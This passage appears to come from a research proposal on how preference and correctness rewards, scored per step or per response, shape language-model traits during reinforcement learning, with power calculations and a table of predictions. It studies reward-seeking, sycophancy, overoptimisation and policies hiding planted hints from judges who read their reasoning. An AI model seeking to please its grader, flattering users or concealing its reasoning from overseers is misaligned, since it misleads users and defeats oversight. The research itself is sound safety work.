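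A policy can also behave well for the wrong reason, such as reward-seeking, in which a model comes to care about pleasing whatever grades it instead of doing the intended task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for this. They took copies of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and fine-tuned them on invented documents about what its grader and another authority, such as users or the law, favor. They then tracked which of the two the model tried to please. Running this test on all the arms could show whether preference rewards make a policy more attentive to its judge than correctness rewards do.

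The result may depend on the base model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. This is a good reason to run the crossed experiment on at least two model families and report them separately, though one failed replication doesn't refute the original finding.

### True quality as optimisation increases

A reward that works well at first can fail under stronger optimisation. To detect this, the laboratory plots the training score and a separate measure of quality against distance from the starting model. The quality measure should come from people who have reference solutions and much more time than the training judges had. Overoptimisation begins where quality starts to fall while the training score is still rising.

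Two numbers summarise each curve. The peak shows how good the policy gets if the developer stops in time, and the fall after the peak shows how much worse it gets if the developer doesn't. One arm could have both the highest peak and the steepest fall, so which arm looks better could depend on the distance chosen for the comparison.

Best-of-$N$ sampling from the base model, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ responses, gives a cheap preview. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than $y$. Shapira and colleagues show that selection changes the average of a trait by exactly

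$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

Suppose 10% of responses contain a convincing false step, and these are also the 10% that score highest. The highest-scoring of $N$ sampled responses then contains such a step with probability $1-0.9^N$, which is 57% when $N=8$ and 99.9% when $N=64$. If the faulty responses score lowest instead, selection almost eliminates them.

The preview covers only short distances from the base model. When no scores tie, the chosen response has a KL distance of $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, or about 1.2 nats for $N=8$ and 3.2 for $N=64$. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per prompt. Selection also can't produce text that the base model never writes, so a signal that does well under selection still needs to be tested in training.

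### Which pressure moved a trait

The final measurements would show that a trait became more common, but not which of the several pressures in an arm's training caused the change. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced trait selection decomposition on 3 December 2026. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that change how common a trait is. The team verified it across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

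The covariance formula above illustrates why such an accounting is possible. If a reward has two parts, $r=r_1+w\,r_2$, then under weak optimisation its effect on a trait also splits in two:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{Cov}(g,r)=\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{Cov}(g,r_1)+\frac{w}{\beta}\mathrm{Cov}(g,r_2)$$

Let $r_1$ be the preference score from the primes example and $r_2$ a correctness check that gives 1 for the right total and 0 for the user's. With $\beta=1$ and $w=0.2$, the preference score raises agreement by about 8.6 points and the check lowers it by 4.2, so the net rise is 4.4. The check cancels about half of the preference score's effect, but someone who saw only the net figure might conclude that the check was useless.

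In a long run, the laboratory would need to repeat this accounting because the policy and the covariances keep changing. It would save responses, scores and trait labels at regular intervals, then apply trait selection decomposition to each arm. If hesitation disappears from the traces, the analysis could help show whether the step scores penalised it or it faded because short traces received higher rewards. Using the framework to compare preference and step rewards is a proposal. The shuffled arm would complement this analysis by showing how far traits drift when the reward has no systematic relation to them.

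### How many prompts, and how many runs

Suppose one policy agrees with false opinions on 30% of prompts and another on 25%. The laboratory wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of prompts per arm is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.30(0.70)+0.25(0.75)\big]}{(0.30-0.25)^2}\approx 1{,}250$$

This assumes that each arm answers different prompts. Giving both arms the same prompts removes some of the noise, and if their answers correlate at 0.5, about 625 prompts are enough.

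The crossed design also asks whether scoring steps helps more under one judge than under the other. That is an interaction, a difference between two differences:

$$I=(p_{\text{pref, step}}-p_{\text{pref, whole}})-(p_{\text{check, step}}-p_{\text{check, whole}})$$

Detecting an interaction of five points takes about 2,500 prompts per cell, twice as many as the simple difference, because four uncertain rates add noise instead of two. The four cells together need about 10,000 responses, compared with 2,500 for the simple difference.

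The prediction that two arms end up alike needs an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the sample was small. The laboratory sets a margin in advance and tests whether the difference lies within it. If both arms have the same rate, near 27.5%, showing that they are within five percentage points of each other requires about 1,370 prompts per arm, and showing that they are within three points requires about 3,800.

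All of these figures concern particular trained policies. With enough prompts, a laboratory can establish that one policy is more sycophantic than another, and still not know whether the methods differ, because a second run of the same method would have produced a different policy. Random seeds, sampled responses and the choice of labels all vary between runs. If the true rates of one method's runs have a standard deviation of $s$, then with $R$ runs per arm and $n$ prompts per run, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

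$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}\left(s^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

More prompts shrink only the second term. If $s$ is three percentage points, an invented but plausible figure, one run per arm with 1,250 prompts gives a standard error of 4.6 points, almost as large as the five-point difference. Unlimited prompts would reduce it only to 4.2. Detecting the difference with 80% power takes eight runs per arm with 1,250 prompts each, or seven with unlimited prompts. Detecting the interaction takes about 14 runs per cell, or 56 in all.

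A small pilot can estimate $s$ before the laboratory commits to a budget. If $s$ is only one point, four runs per arm are enough for the simple difference. Each repeat should also retrain the scorer on a fresh sample of labels, because collecting labels is part of the method. Small models are better suited to this many runs, so the laboratory might run the full design on models of a few billion parameters and repeat only the decisive arms on a larger one. With so many arms and measures, some differences will look significant by chance, so the laboratory should name one main comparison for each hypothesis beforehand.

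### What each result would count against

| Result | Hypothesis it would count against |
|---|---|
| Preference and step scores rank the same traces alike, apart from noise | The two signals carry different information about the base model's responses |
| Spread preference learns faster than response preference but ends within the margin | Finer timing alone changes what a policy finally learns |
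| Spread preference ends outside the margin, after both arms converge | This implementation only redistributes credit |
| Step check ends level with response check on accuracy and hidden errors | Step labels add lasting information to a single verdict on the whole response |
| Pooled step check does as well as step check, and both beat response check | The gain comes from crediting the right line |
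| Step preference is as sycophantic as response preference | Scoring smaller units removes sycophancy whoever judges |
| Both correctness arms are as sycophantic as both preference arms | Asking for preferences causes the sycophancy |
| The step score rises, but accuracy and reliance on the steps do not | The signal improves the policy's reasoning |
| Trained traces help the untrained model to answer correctly | Training taught only the look of reasoning |
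| Policies mention planted hints equally often whether or not the judge reads the trace | Showing judges the trace encourages concealment |
| Quality falls as early and as far under step check as under response preference | Step scores resist overoptimisation better |
| The shuffled arm moves a trait as much as the others do | The content of the reward moved that trait |
| A difference appears in one model family and not in another | The effect belongs to the method in general |
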